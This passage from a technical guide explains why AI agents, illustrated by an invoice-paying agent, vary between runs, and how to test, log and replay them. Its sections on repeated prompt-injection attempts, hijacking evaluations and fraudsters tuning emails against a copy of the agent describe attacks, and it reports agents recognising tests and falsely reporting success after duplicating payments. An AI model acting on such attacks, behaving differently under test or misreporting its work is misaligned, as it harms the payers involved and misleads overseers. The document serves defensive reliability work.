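Here `z_i` is the score of token i, `p_i` is its probability, `K` is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and `T` is the temperature, a setting that controls how predictable the choice is.

Suppose the agent has matched an invoice and only two calls are plausible: `pay_invoice`, with a score of 2, and `get_payment_history`, with a score of 1. (A real call takes several tokens, but the first token where the two differ determines the choice.) At temperature 1, the probability of calling `pay_invoice` is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by 0.5 doubles them to 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 88%.

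| Temperature | `pay_invoice` | `get_payment_history` | Two runs choose the same call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 79% |

The software chooses a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, it chooses `pay_invoice` if the number is below 0.73. The numbers come from an algorithm whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting value, the seed. In principle, then, the software makes the same choice whenever the seed and the scores are the same. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

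Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next scores, so one different token can change everything after it. Many current models also write out long reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before they call a tool. Two runs can diverge in that reasoning and lead to different tool calls.

### Arithmetic and other users' traffic

Temperature 0 should give the same answer every time, but on most servers it doesn't. Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Python's ordinary numbers have about 16 digits, but the same thing happens, as in this example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism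 in LLM Inference*:

```python
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20    # gives 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)    # gives 0.1
```

A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding the numbers in a different order can change the scores' last digits. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) and got exactly the same result each time. A GPU does many calculations at once, and many engineers thought that it adds up the results in whatever order they finish, so the same request could lead to different actions. The lab showed that this is not the main reason for the differences, because the calculations a model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which part of the chip finishes first.

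The main reason is batching. A server processes requests from many users together because this is faster, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides up each sum. In a large batch, each core can work on whole sums. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order of the additions. The standard versions of these calculations are not batch-invariant, meaning that the result of a request can depend on the size of the batch.

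No text passes between users, but the model's scores may vary slightly with how busy the server is, which the company can't see. The same invoice may therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight.

In September 2025, the lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. Starting at the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed. When the researchers repeated the test with batch-invariant calculations instead of the standard ones, all 1,000 answers were identical.

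Batching affects what a model decides much less than how it words its response. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* compared models' responses under different batching conditions, including whether they refused harmful requests. Of 63 apparent changes in behaviour, 17 were genuine, which implies a genuine change rate of about 0.16%. In a follow-up on 55 changed results, a standard server reproduced 22 of the changes and a batch-invariant server reproduced none. An agent makes many decisions in a row, so its runs would diverge more often than a single response does.

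### The cost of the fix and its adoption

Batch-invariant calculations are slower. Using a smaller model on one GPU, Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers at 26 seconds on a standard server, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a different method, found that when one request that needed determinism joined ten that did not, the whole batch had to use the slower calculations and throughput fell by 56%.

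Two widely used open-source programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, now offer the fix. SGLang's developers announced it within two weeks of the lab's post, in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM had basic support by October 2025, according to its *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025). More than a year later, the fix is still optional in both. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* calls it a beta feature that may reduce performance, and lists the models on which the developers have verified it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* shows that the setting is off by default.

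Batch-invariant calculations also don't cover everything that can alter a result. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored work from an earlier request, so determinism has to hold across the whole system. The number of GPUs can also alter the result, so a company that moves its model from one GPU to four should repeat its tests. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* proposes calculations that give identical results regardless of the number of GPUs.

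Deterministic serving may become faster. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast standard calculations and pads batches to a common shape, so that the order of the additions stays the same. *LLM-42* suggests that the loss of speed may be why operators currently use deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification. A company that rents a hosted model can't turn on deterministic serving itself.

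### Which models still accept a temperature or a seed

Several providers have withdrawn the temperature setting from their newer models. The rows below for hosted models come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

| Model | Temperature setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
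| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Developers should omit it, and some values cause an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | The service ignores it |
| Open-weight models on the company's own vLLM or SGLang server | Supported, along with a seed |

The Chinese company Moonshot AI also fixes the temperature in its hosted API for Kimi when the model supports reasoning. One reason for these changes is that a low temperature can make reasoning worse. *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) reports that Google advised Gemini 3 users to leave the temperature at 1 because lower values could cause loops and worse performance in mathematics.

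The loss of the temperature setting is easiest to overlook in Gemini 3.6 Flash, because a program that sends `temperature=0` still gets a normal response. The software developer Schmalbach reports that Google has told developers to remove such settings and that later generations of Gemini will reject requests that include them.

Seeds give only weak control over the output of hosted models, even where they work. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* offers only a "best effort" to return the same response. A July 2026 copy of the page still includes an example that sets both a seed and a temperature of 0 for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the company runs its own SGLang server, deterministic mode makes the same seed give the same response even above temperature 0.

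### Changes outside the model call

Sometimes the model received different input for the same invoice because something else in its context had changed.

**The model may have changed.** Providers retire models, which forces companies to switch. OpenAI, for example, set 10 August 2026 as the shutdown date for `gpt-5.2-chat-latest`. A new model can also have different defaults. Claude Opus 5.5 reasons at medium effort by default, and Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Anthropic warns that a request that doesn't set the effort level still succeeds after the switch, and that the change appears only in cost, speed and results. A company can also arrange for an older model to take over when Claude Fable 5.2's safety filters decline a request. The older model doesn't receive the earlier reasoning, so the run may finish differently.

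**Tool descriptions and instruction files.** The operator of the notes server can rewrite a description between Monday and Tuesday. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it reads, and strongly recommends checking them. Claude Fable 5.2's API can return an error when the tool list changes partway through a conversation. This error reveals a change within one run, but two separate runs can have different lists without any error.

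The same request can lead to different actions because live data or timing differs between runs. A colleague may correct a purchase order between two runs, or a lookup may fail in one and succeed in the other. GPT-6 can also continue working while a slow tool runs, so the speed of the accounting software can affect which data the model has received when it selects its next action.

An agent's conversation history and memory can change how it handles the same request. If the agent handles a day's invoices in one conversation, invoice 2217 may follow a disputed invoice on Monday and a routine one on Tuesday. The company can remove this source of variation by starting a new conversation for each invoice and giving the agent no memory of earlier ones.

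### Finding the cause

The company can separate these causes by holding one thing constant at a time. To do this, it needs the full text the model received in both runs, which the host has to save during each run.

1. Find the first tool call that differs, and compare everything the model had received up to that point in each run. If the texts differ, the difference is the first suspect.
2. Compare the model's name and settings, and check whether another model took over.
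3. If everything matches, send the saved text to the model again, perhaps 50 times, without executing the calls it writes. If the calls vary, the variation comes from sampling or arithmetic.
4. On the company's own server, set the temperature to 0 and repeat the test while the server is busy with other requests. If the calls stop varying, the cause was sampling.
5. If they still vary, turn on batch invariance. If the variation then stops, the cause was arithmetic.

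The third step must not use the real payment program, or the test could pay the supplier. To continue a test beyond one call, the company can use stand-in tools that always return the same result for the same arguments. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes ten such tools, built so that any differences between runs came from the model.

With most hosted models, the company can't do the last two steps because it controls neither the temperature nor the batching. It can still count how often the model writes each call, and that count is more useful for deciding whether to trust the agent with payments. If all 50 calls match, the difference may just be rare, so the company should run more attempts before ruling out sampling.

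### How small differences compound

If two runs of a 50-step task have a 98% chance of matching at each step, and the steps are independent, the whole runs have a 36% chance of matching (0.98^50). For whole runs to match 95% of the time, each step would have to match about 99.9% of the time. The invoice agent needs fewer steps. If it takes eight, whole runs would match 85% of the time at the same 98% rate per step.

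Whole runs can match more or less often than they would if the steps were independent. If every step matches on the 98% of invoices that are clear, and no step matches on the 2% that are confusing, then each step matches 98% of the time, and so do whole runs. If instead every pair of runs differs at exactly one of the 50 steps, and each step is equally likely to be the one, then each step still matches 98% of the time, but whole runs never match. A 98% match rate for single steps is therefore consistent with any rate from 0% to 98% for whole runs, so a company that wants to know the rate for whole runs has to measure it directly.

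Runs of real agents tend to separate early, which also counts against a model in which small differences accumulate evenly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the first different token came within the first 1% of a run. For one coding model, the median position of that token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0, so the lower temperature delayed the split but didn't prevent it. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of agents that place medical orders, runs that diverged typically did so at the first action in three of the four combinations of model and temperature. After an early split, the two runs read different tool results, so the chance that a later step matches is no longer fixed or independent of earlier steps.

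### Same text, same actions, same outcome

Whether two runs count as the same depends on whether the company compares their text, actions or outcomes. The text is identical if the model wrote exactly the same words. The actions are identical if it made the same tool calls with the same arguments in the same order. The outcomes are identical if the same supplier received the same amount for the same invoice and the company's records ended up the same.

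Some differences in text have no effect on the agent's actions, such as different wording in its final message, but even a very small difference can have a large effect. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a database query selects records with the status "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. For the invoice agent, $1,840 and $1,480 differ only in the order of two digits.

Different actions often lead to the same outcome. For example, it rarely matters whether the agent looks up the supplier or the order first. How often the outcome stays the same varies between models. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, some groups of runs with a Qwen model took different paths to the same medical orders. With a Llama model, every group that took different paths also ended with different orders.

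Identical actions can also have different outcomes. The payment program looks up the account number itself, so the same call pays a different account after staff update the supplier's record.

For payments, the company should require identical outcomes but tolerate some variation in the steps the agent takes, except for steps that serve as checks. If the agent looks at the payment history in only 27% of runs, the company can't count on it to notice a suspicious change in a supplier's invoices. If that lookup matters, the payment program should do it every time.

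### What determinism would not fix

Suppose the company runs its own model with every source of variation removed. If the agent reads a supplier's European-style "1.840,00" as $1.84, it will repeat that mistake on every attempt. The fault is easier to reproduce and correct, but comparing two runs no longer reveals it. If the agent's output varied, the two results might differ and prompt someone to look. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic inference in general because variability is, in its view, central to how these models work. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic runs for diagnosis, without suggesting that every agent should operate that way.

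Determinism also applies only to identical inputs. "Invoice no. 2217" and "Invoice #2217" mean the same to an accountant, but the model receives different inputs and produces different scores. If `pay_invoice` and `get_payment_history` are nearly tied, rewording the request can reverse their order, as a rounding difference can, and usually changes the scores much more. Batch invariance removes the rounding difference but not the near-tie.

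A supplier rarely sends exactly the same email twice, so perfect repeatability on saved invoices is weak evidence of how the agent will handle next month's. Repeatability could even help a fraudster, who could find a misleading email that works against a copy of the agent and expect it to work again whenever the rest of the input is the same. If the agent samples its calls, the same email might fail on some attempts.

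## Testing an agent whose behaviour varies

If the invoice agent pays one test invoice correctly, the company learns that it can do so, but not how often it will. An agent that got half its invoices wrong would still pass that test half the time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes a programming task that the model Qwen3-32B attempted twice at temperature 0. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, and then it wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

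### What to measure

The basic measure is the success rate of a single run, or pass@1. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains two others, which cover several attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the formulas are:

```
pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k
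pass^k = p^k
```

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the two measures quickly move apart:

| Runs | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 43% |

Pass@k suits work where someone can recognize a correct result and discard the rest, such as code that has to pass automatic tests. Pass^k suits work where every result takes effect, such as the invoice agent's payments. A correct payment on the second attempt doesn't recover money wrongly paid on the first. The single-run rate is useful for planning. At 90%, staff would have to correct about 40 of the company's 400 invoices a month.

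The company shouldn't apply these formulas to an average over many tasks, because some tasks are much easier than others. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one agent solved 34.4% of its tasks in a single run. If every task had that success rate, the agent would have solved only 0.5% of them in all five runs. It actually solved 15.5% in all five, because it solved some tasks almost every time. It's better to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose the agent handles a test invoice correctly in 9 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of those runs, and 84 of them leave out the failure, so the estimated chance of three successes in a row is 84/120, or 70%.

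The company also has to decide what counts as success. Anthropic advises checking the final state of the system, since an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. For the invoice agent, the test should compare the supplier, amount and invoice number in a copy of the payment program with an answer a person has checked. Answer keys can be wrong too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

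### Why three studies give different impressions

Three studies from 2026 ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* used programming tasks, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* used office tasks with ten deterministic stand-in tools. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use items such as access tokens and download links before they expire and without altering them.

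| Study | Runs | Temperature | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* | 60,000 (500 tasks, 12 set-ups, 10 runs each) | 0, and each model's recommended setting | Scores on the whole benchmark | Scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points |
| *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* | 1,140 (19 tasks, 6 models, 10 runs each) | 1.0 | Tool calls and final text | Average similarity of 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for arguments, with final texts identical less than 5% of the time |
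| Wang and colleagues | 2,259 (25 models, about 3 runs per task) | 0 | Scores on each task | Same result every time in 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs |

Agents look fairly repeatable in the last study and less so in the other two. Temperature explains less of this variation than one might expect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between scores for any of the models, and it cut one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

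A benchmark score is an average, so it can hide variation between runs when one task changes from success to failure and another changes the other way. The agent with the 34.4% success rate solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. It therefore had mixed results on about 37% of tasks, although no set-up's overall score varied by more than 6 points.

The 86.6% agreement in the study by Wang and colleagues includes repeated failure as well as repeated success. On one of the 33 tasks, every model failed, which added to the agreement without showing that any model was reliable. Three runs are also too few to reveal much. An agent that succeeded 95% of the time on every task would still get the same result in all three runs on 86% of tasks. The variation in the study was less evenly spread, with most of it coming from eight tasks, several of which involved expiring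 credentials or limits on how often the agent could send requests. Programming tasks leave more choices open, which may be another reason why programming agents varied more.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* compared tool calls across runs, so looking up "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another counted as a difference even if both found the same person. Differences in the choice and order of tools predicted failure, but differences in arguments did not. The half of the model-task combinations with more consistent tool choice and order had 90.2% correct runs, compared with 61.2% for the other half. But hard tasks could cause both inconsistency and failure. The result for arguments is also a poor guide to payments, where a different amount is nearly always an error.

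The company should run each invoice through the agent several times and count how many invoices are paid correctly on every run. Rabanser and colleagues ran a similar test on 15 models, with five runs per task and temperature set to 0 where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and two years of new models had brought little improvement. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer service tasks.

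### How many runs a rare failure needs

Suppose the agent handles 300 independent test invoices without a wrong payment. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of no wrong payments in 300 invoices would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A higher error rate would make this result less likely, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%.

By the same reasoning, the upper limit after n clean runs is the rate p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. For small p, that is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

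| Clean runs | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong payments this still allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

This company would take about two years to process 10,000 invoices. The agent may make far fewer than 100 wrong payments in that time, and its true error rate could be zero, but 300 clean runs can't establish that. If one of the 300 had ended in a wrong payment, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

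To work out how many runs it needs, the company can divide 3 by the error rate it can accept. If it can accept one wrong payment in 1,000, it needs 3,000 clean runs. At 20 cents each, they would cost $600, which is less than the $1,840 due on invoice 2217. For a rate of one in a million, it would need 3 million runs, so it is better to prevent such errors with a rule in the payment program. The company can test that program directly by sending it the worst calls it can think of, without waiting for the model to write one.

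The rule of three assumes independent runs. If the company tests 30 invoices ten times each, it has 300 runs, but the ten runs of one invoice may all succeed or fail for the same reason. If repeated runs always agree, the company has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit on the error rate is 10%. Anthropic recommends treating related test questions as a group when calculating the uncertainty of a score. For the same number of runs, testing 300 different invoices once gives a better estimate of the overall error rate than testing 30 invoices ten times. Repeats are more useful for finding out whether a failure is rare or happens every time, and for checking cases where an error would be expensive.

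The test invoices also have to resemble the real ones. If one invoice in 500 comes with a false change of bank details, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none. The company should test such cases separately and in larger numbers, and report their results separately, because a good average can hide a high failure rate on a rare type.

Reworded instructions are also worth testing. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled simulated faults well, such as a tool timing out, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Tests of the invoice agent would therefore vary the layout, number format and wording of invoices and emails, and also make some lookups fail.

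### When an attacker can try again

An attacker needs only one success, so pass@k measures the attacker's chances, and 300 clean runs are not enough. To keep the chance of any success in 100 independent attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be no more than about 0.05%. The company would need about 5,800 clean runs to show that, even if the test emails were a random sample of what attackers send.

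In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent using an October 2024 Claude model carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25. If the attempts had been independent and every task had the same success rate, it would have reached almost 100%. Newer models start from much lower rates. On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

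Attackers can also change their methods. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for the same Claude model, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the increase did not come from fitting the attacks to the test. Passing any number of tests with old malicious emails therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the success rate of new ones. The company should have someone try to break its own agent, and rely on the payment program's rules to limit the damage from unanticipated attacks.

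### Which changes call for a new test

A test result applies to the agent as it was during the test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what a financial firm's agent may do and how well the firm has tested it. Each record would include an expiry date and a list of changes that make it invalid. The records in the paper's two worked examples last one month at most. In another example, the record for a bank's payments agent becomes invalid when the vendor releases a new model version, and the agent must be retested before it has a valid record again.

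A new version of a model can be less reliable than the last. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in 71% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 49% and GPT-5.2 in 75%. A company that had tested its agent with GPT-5 and then switched to GPT-5.1 without retesting could have made the agent less reliable without knowing it. The computers that run the test can also affect the results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on a programming benchmark between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

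Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one. For the invoice agent, a reasonable division would be:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model, reasoning effort or agent software | Everything |
| Prompt or tool description | Everything, because the model reads this text in every run |
| New tool or wider permission | The inventory of what the agent can do, then everything, including attacks |
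| Higher payment limit | The payment program's rules, and invoices between the old and new limits |
| New kind of invoice, such as one in a foreign currency | Many examples of the new kind and a sample of the old ones |
| New servers or computing set-up | A sample of old cases, including slow and failed lookups |

The company should run the old and new versions on the same invoices and compare the results invoice by invoice, because two versions can have the same average even when the new one fails invoices the old one always handled correctly. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by sorting tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, then testing whether tasks have moved between groups.

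Small changes in a low error rate are hard to detect. If the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the company would need about 2,300 separate runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-percentage-point improvement in a benchmark score takes nine complete evaluations of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

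A hosted model or an outside server can also change without notice. Anthropic therefore suggests keeping a set of tasks that the agent should nearly always pass and running it continuously. If the company tests 20 invoices a day, its chance of noticing a new fault on any given day is 88% if the fault affects 10% of invoices, but only 18% if it affects 1%.

### What a test before deployment cannot establish

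Testing before deployment can reveal faults and give an upper limit on the error rate for the kinds of invoice in the test. It can't show how the agent will handle other kinds, or how it will behave after its model or data change. Results from one setting may not apply in another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but had a 78.6% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. Hsu and colleagues also warn that agents may recognize a test, which would make good behaviour in testing weaker evidence of good behaviour after deployment.

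The company can continue testing after launch by having staff check payments before they go out. With a $1,000 limit on unattended payments, staff would check about 120 invoices a month between $1,000 and $5,000, reaching 300 in two and a half months. If none needed correcting, the upper limit on the error rate for that group would be about 1%, this time based on real invoices. This estimate depends on staff noticing errors. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally giving reviewers a proposal that contains a deliberate mistake, and blocking it if they approve it. If reviewers miss many of these mistakes, 300 approved payments are poor evidence for raising the limit.

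## Recording runs so that they can be reconstructed

Suppose a supplier complains that it never received the $1,840 due on invoice 2217, although the bank statement shows a payment three months ago. The company could rerun the agent, giving it the same invoice and letting it call the model and tools again. It could replay the original run from a recording, with software returning the saved responses instead of calling the model and tools. Or it could try to explain the payment by finding out what caused it and who allowed it.

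Rerunning an agent shows what it does now, which may differ from what it did in the original run. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a technical report on a recorder for agent runs, written by the recorder's developer, calls running a hosted model again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". After three months, the provider may have retired the model, and staff may have edited the order.

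A replay avoids both problems. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a method in which software hashes each complete request to the model, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions, and looks up the response saved under that hash. It finds tool results by the tool's name and arguments. Numerical non-determinism has no effect because the replay doesn't recompute the model's output. But if someone changes one word of the prompt, the hash no longer matches and there is no response to return. NovaFabric's replay with recorded responses then stops with an error. That is the right choice for payments, because a replay that switched to live tools could pay the supplier again.

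### What the record must hold

| Item | Rerun | Replay | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Tool descriptions as they stood | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Full context before each model call | Only the starting input | Needed | Needed |
| Model responses, tool arguments and results | For comparison | Needed | Needed |
| Orders and supplier records as they stood | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
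| Identities, approvals and times | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

*AgentRewind* (2026), a system for returning an agent to an earlier point in its work, writes one record for each model call and each tool call. A model record holds the messages, settings, tool schemas and response. A tool record holds the name, arguments, result and any error. *Agentao* (2026) also requires a record of the permission decision for every attempted call, and of the start and end of every call that runs. Denied calls stay in the record, so the company could see that its agent tried to pay $6,000 before it paid $3,000.

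*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends saving both the settings the company requested and those its software sent to the provider. Even these records may not show which settings the model used, since Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a temperature and ignores it.

The NSA recommends logging exact parameters, identities and, where feasible, hashes of results. A hash can confirm that a saved result is genuine, but nobody can recover the result from it, so replaying a run requires the full text of the result. The agency also found that many MCP implementations log nothing or only minimal operational data.

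### Following one request through several logs

When the invoice agent files a note, the host, the notes server and the database behind it may each write a log entry. The July 2026 revision of MCP documents three optional keys for linking such entries, which travel in a request's metadata:

- `traceparent` identifies the whole operation and the step that sent the request.
- `tracestate` carries extra data for particular tracing products.
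- `baggage` carries labels that later services can read.

A `traceparent` looks like this:

```json
"traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
```

The long middle part stays the same from one service to the next, so an investigator can search every log for it. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) describes following one operation from the host through the server to whatever the server calls. Some software already used these keys, and the Model Context Protocol documented them so that developers would not choose different names and break the links.

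A trace identifier doesn't prove who made a request, because any program can write that identifier. If an accountant and the agent share a login, or a server passes on a client's token, the log can name the wrong actor, and a trace identifier doesn't correct it. A Kubernetes proposal uses `baggage` to carry the identity of the user who delegated authority. This helps only if a trusted program writes the identity and each service checks it against the credential. Using `baggage` also sends the identity to every service along the way, including any run by outsiders.

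### How one payment can become two

Suppose the invoice agent reaches the payment program through MCP. Under the July revision, a client whose connection breaks must send its request again with a new identifier. A payment could then go as follows:

1. The client sends request 41, to pay $1,840 for invoice 2217.
2. The payment program passes it to the bank, which pays.
3. The connection breaks before the reply reaches the client.
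4. The client sends the same payment again as request 42.
5. The payment program treats request 42 as new, and the bank pays again.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat a broken connection as a cancellation and recommends that it stop work as soon as practical. But the protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) warns that the server may already have finished, and cancelling a payment request doesn't return money the bank has already sent.

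The earlier rule, which rejects invoices already paid, prevents the second payment only if the first payment is on the list when request 42 arrives. If the bank is still processing request 41, both requests can pass.

An agent that checks whether an action took effect before retrying can still repeat it if the first request is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes, many with faults such as lost replies. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before retrying. When the first request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of episodes, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

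Li proves that no amount of checking can rule out a duplicate payment on retry unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. An agent that finds no payment can't tell whether the first request was lost or will arrive later. If it retries after ten minutes in case the request was lost, it will also retry when the request is due to arrive after an hour, and the supplier will receive both payments.

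An idempotency key is a label that makes repeats of a request count once. The client creates it before the first attempt and sends the same key with every retry, even though the MCP request identifier changes. The payment program could handle it like this:

```python
def pay_once(key, payment):
    if not store.claim(key, payment):
        return store.result(key, payment)
    result = bank.pay(payment, key)
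    store.save(key, result)
    return result
```

`claim` saves the key and the payment details in one indivisible step, and fails if the key already exists. Request 42 therefore gets the result of request 41, or "pending" if the bank hasn't replied. `result` should return an error if the key is the same but the amount differs. The bank has to honour the key too, because the connection between the payment program and the bank can also break. If the bank doesn't support keys, a person should check the account before anyone retries.

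In Li's experiments, offering a key on every action that changed something reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. When agents retried delayed requests with the original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key. Only two retries used a new key, and each caused a duplicate.

The model therefore shouldn't write the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) generates the key by hashing the agent, the action, its details and a time period. With one-hour periods, attempts at the same payment at 9:59 and 10:01 would have different keys. The company can avoid this if its mail software numbers each invoice on arrival and the host attaches that number to the payment. If the supplier emails the same invoice twice, the copies get different numbers, but the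 rule against paying an invoice twice still applies.

Returning an agent to an earlier point can cause the same error, because the model may write a new payment reference, which the bank will treat as a new payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once. MCP servers can label a tool safe to repeat, but the label is only a hint, and clients shouldn't trust it from an untrusted server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

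### Finding the step that caused an error

An agent's own explanation, like the PocketOS agent's, is only weak evidence of why it acted. Agents can be wrong even about what they did. In Li's experiments, they reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. That result concerns outcomes rather than reasons, but it also supports treating an agent's explanation as a lead to check.

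*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests whether a step caused an outcome by changing that step and rerunning the agent from there. The software restores the exact instructions, tool descriptions and message history the model had received before the step. It can then let the model choose again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. Because each continuation may differ, the software repeats the test many times and reports the change in the rate of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

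Suppose the invoice agent paid the wrong amount after reading an email. The company restores the agent to the step where it chose the payment and has it choose again 50 times, using stand-in tools. If the agent pays the wrong amount 20 times, the error rate is 40%, compared with 100% when the original choice is kept. The company then removes one sentence from the email and repeats the test. If the error disappears, that sentence contributed to it.

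Rerunning an early step also reruns every step after it, so a harmless lookup can appear to affect the outcome. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which having the model choose again still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

Some errors require two mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a wrong payment only if it misreads the amount and also misses the mismatch with the order, and each mistake has an independent 30% chance of recurring when its step is repeated. Repeating one step cuts the error rate from 100% to 30%, a fall of 70 points. Repeating both cuts it to 9%, a fall of 91 points, so adding the two separate effects (140 points) overstates the total. Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over every order of adding the steps. Here each step lowers the error rate by 70 points if added first and 21 if added second, so each gets (70 + 21) / 2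 = 45.5 points. In a synthetic test with the same 91-point total, the software estimated 44 and 45 points.

Replays were exact with a local model that ran one request at a time with a fixed seed. For other models, the software measures how often the replayed action matches the original, but Shah reports no match rates for hosted models. The accuracy tests used artificial cases with known causes. The method doesn't cover tools with real side effects. It can estimate how much a step or a sentence affected the outcome, provided the model is still available, but it can't establish who should have prevented the error.

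### Keeping variation out of the accounts

A company may not need to know why the model chose each step if it can show why it accepted the result. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, October 2026) proposes letting a model's work vary, then using a fixed check to decide whether the result may become official. The company sets the conditions for the check before the run, and the model can't change them.

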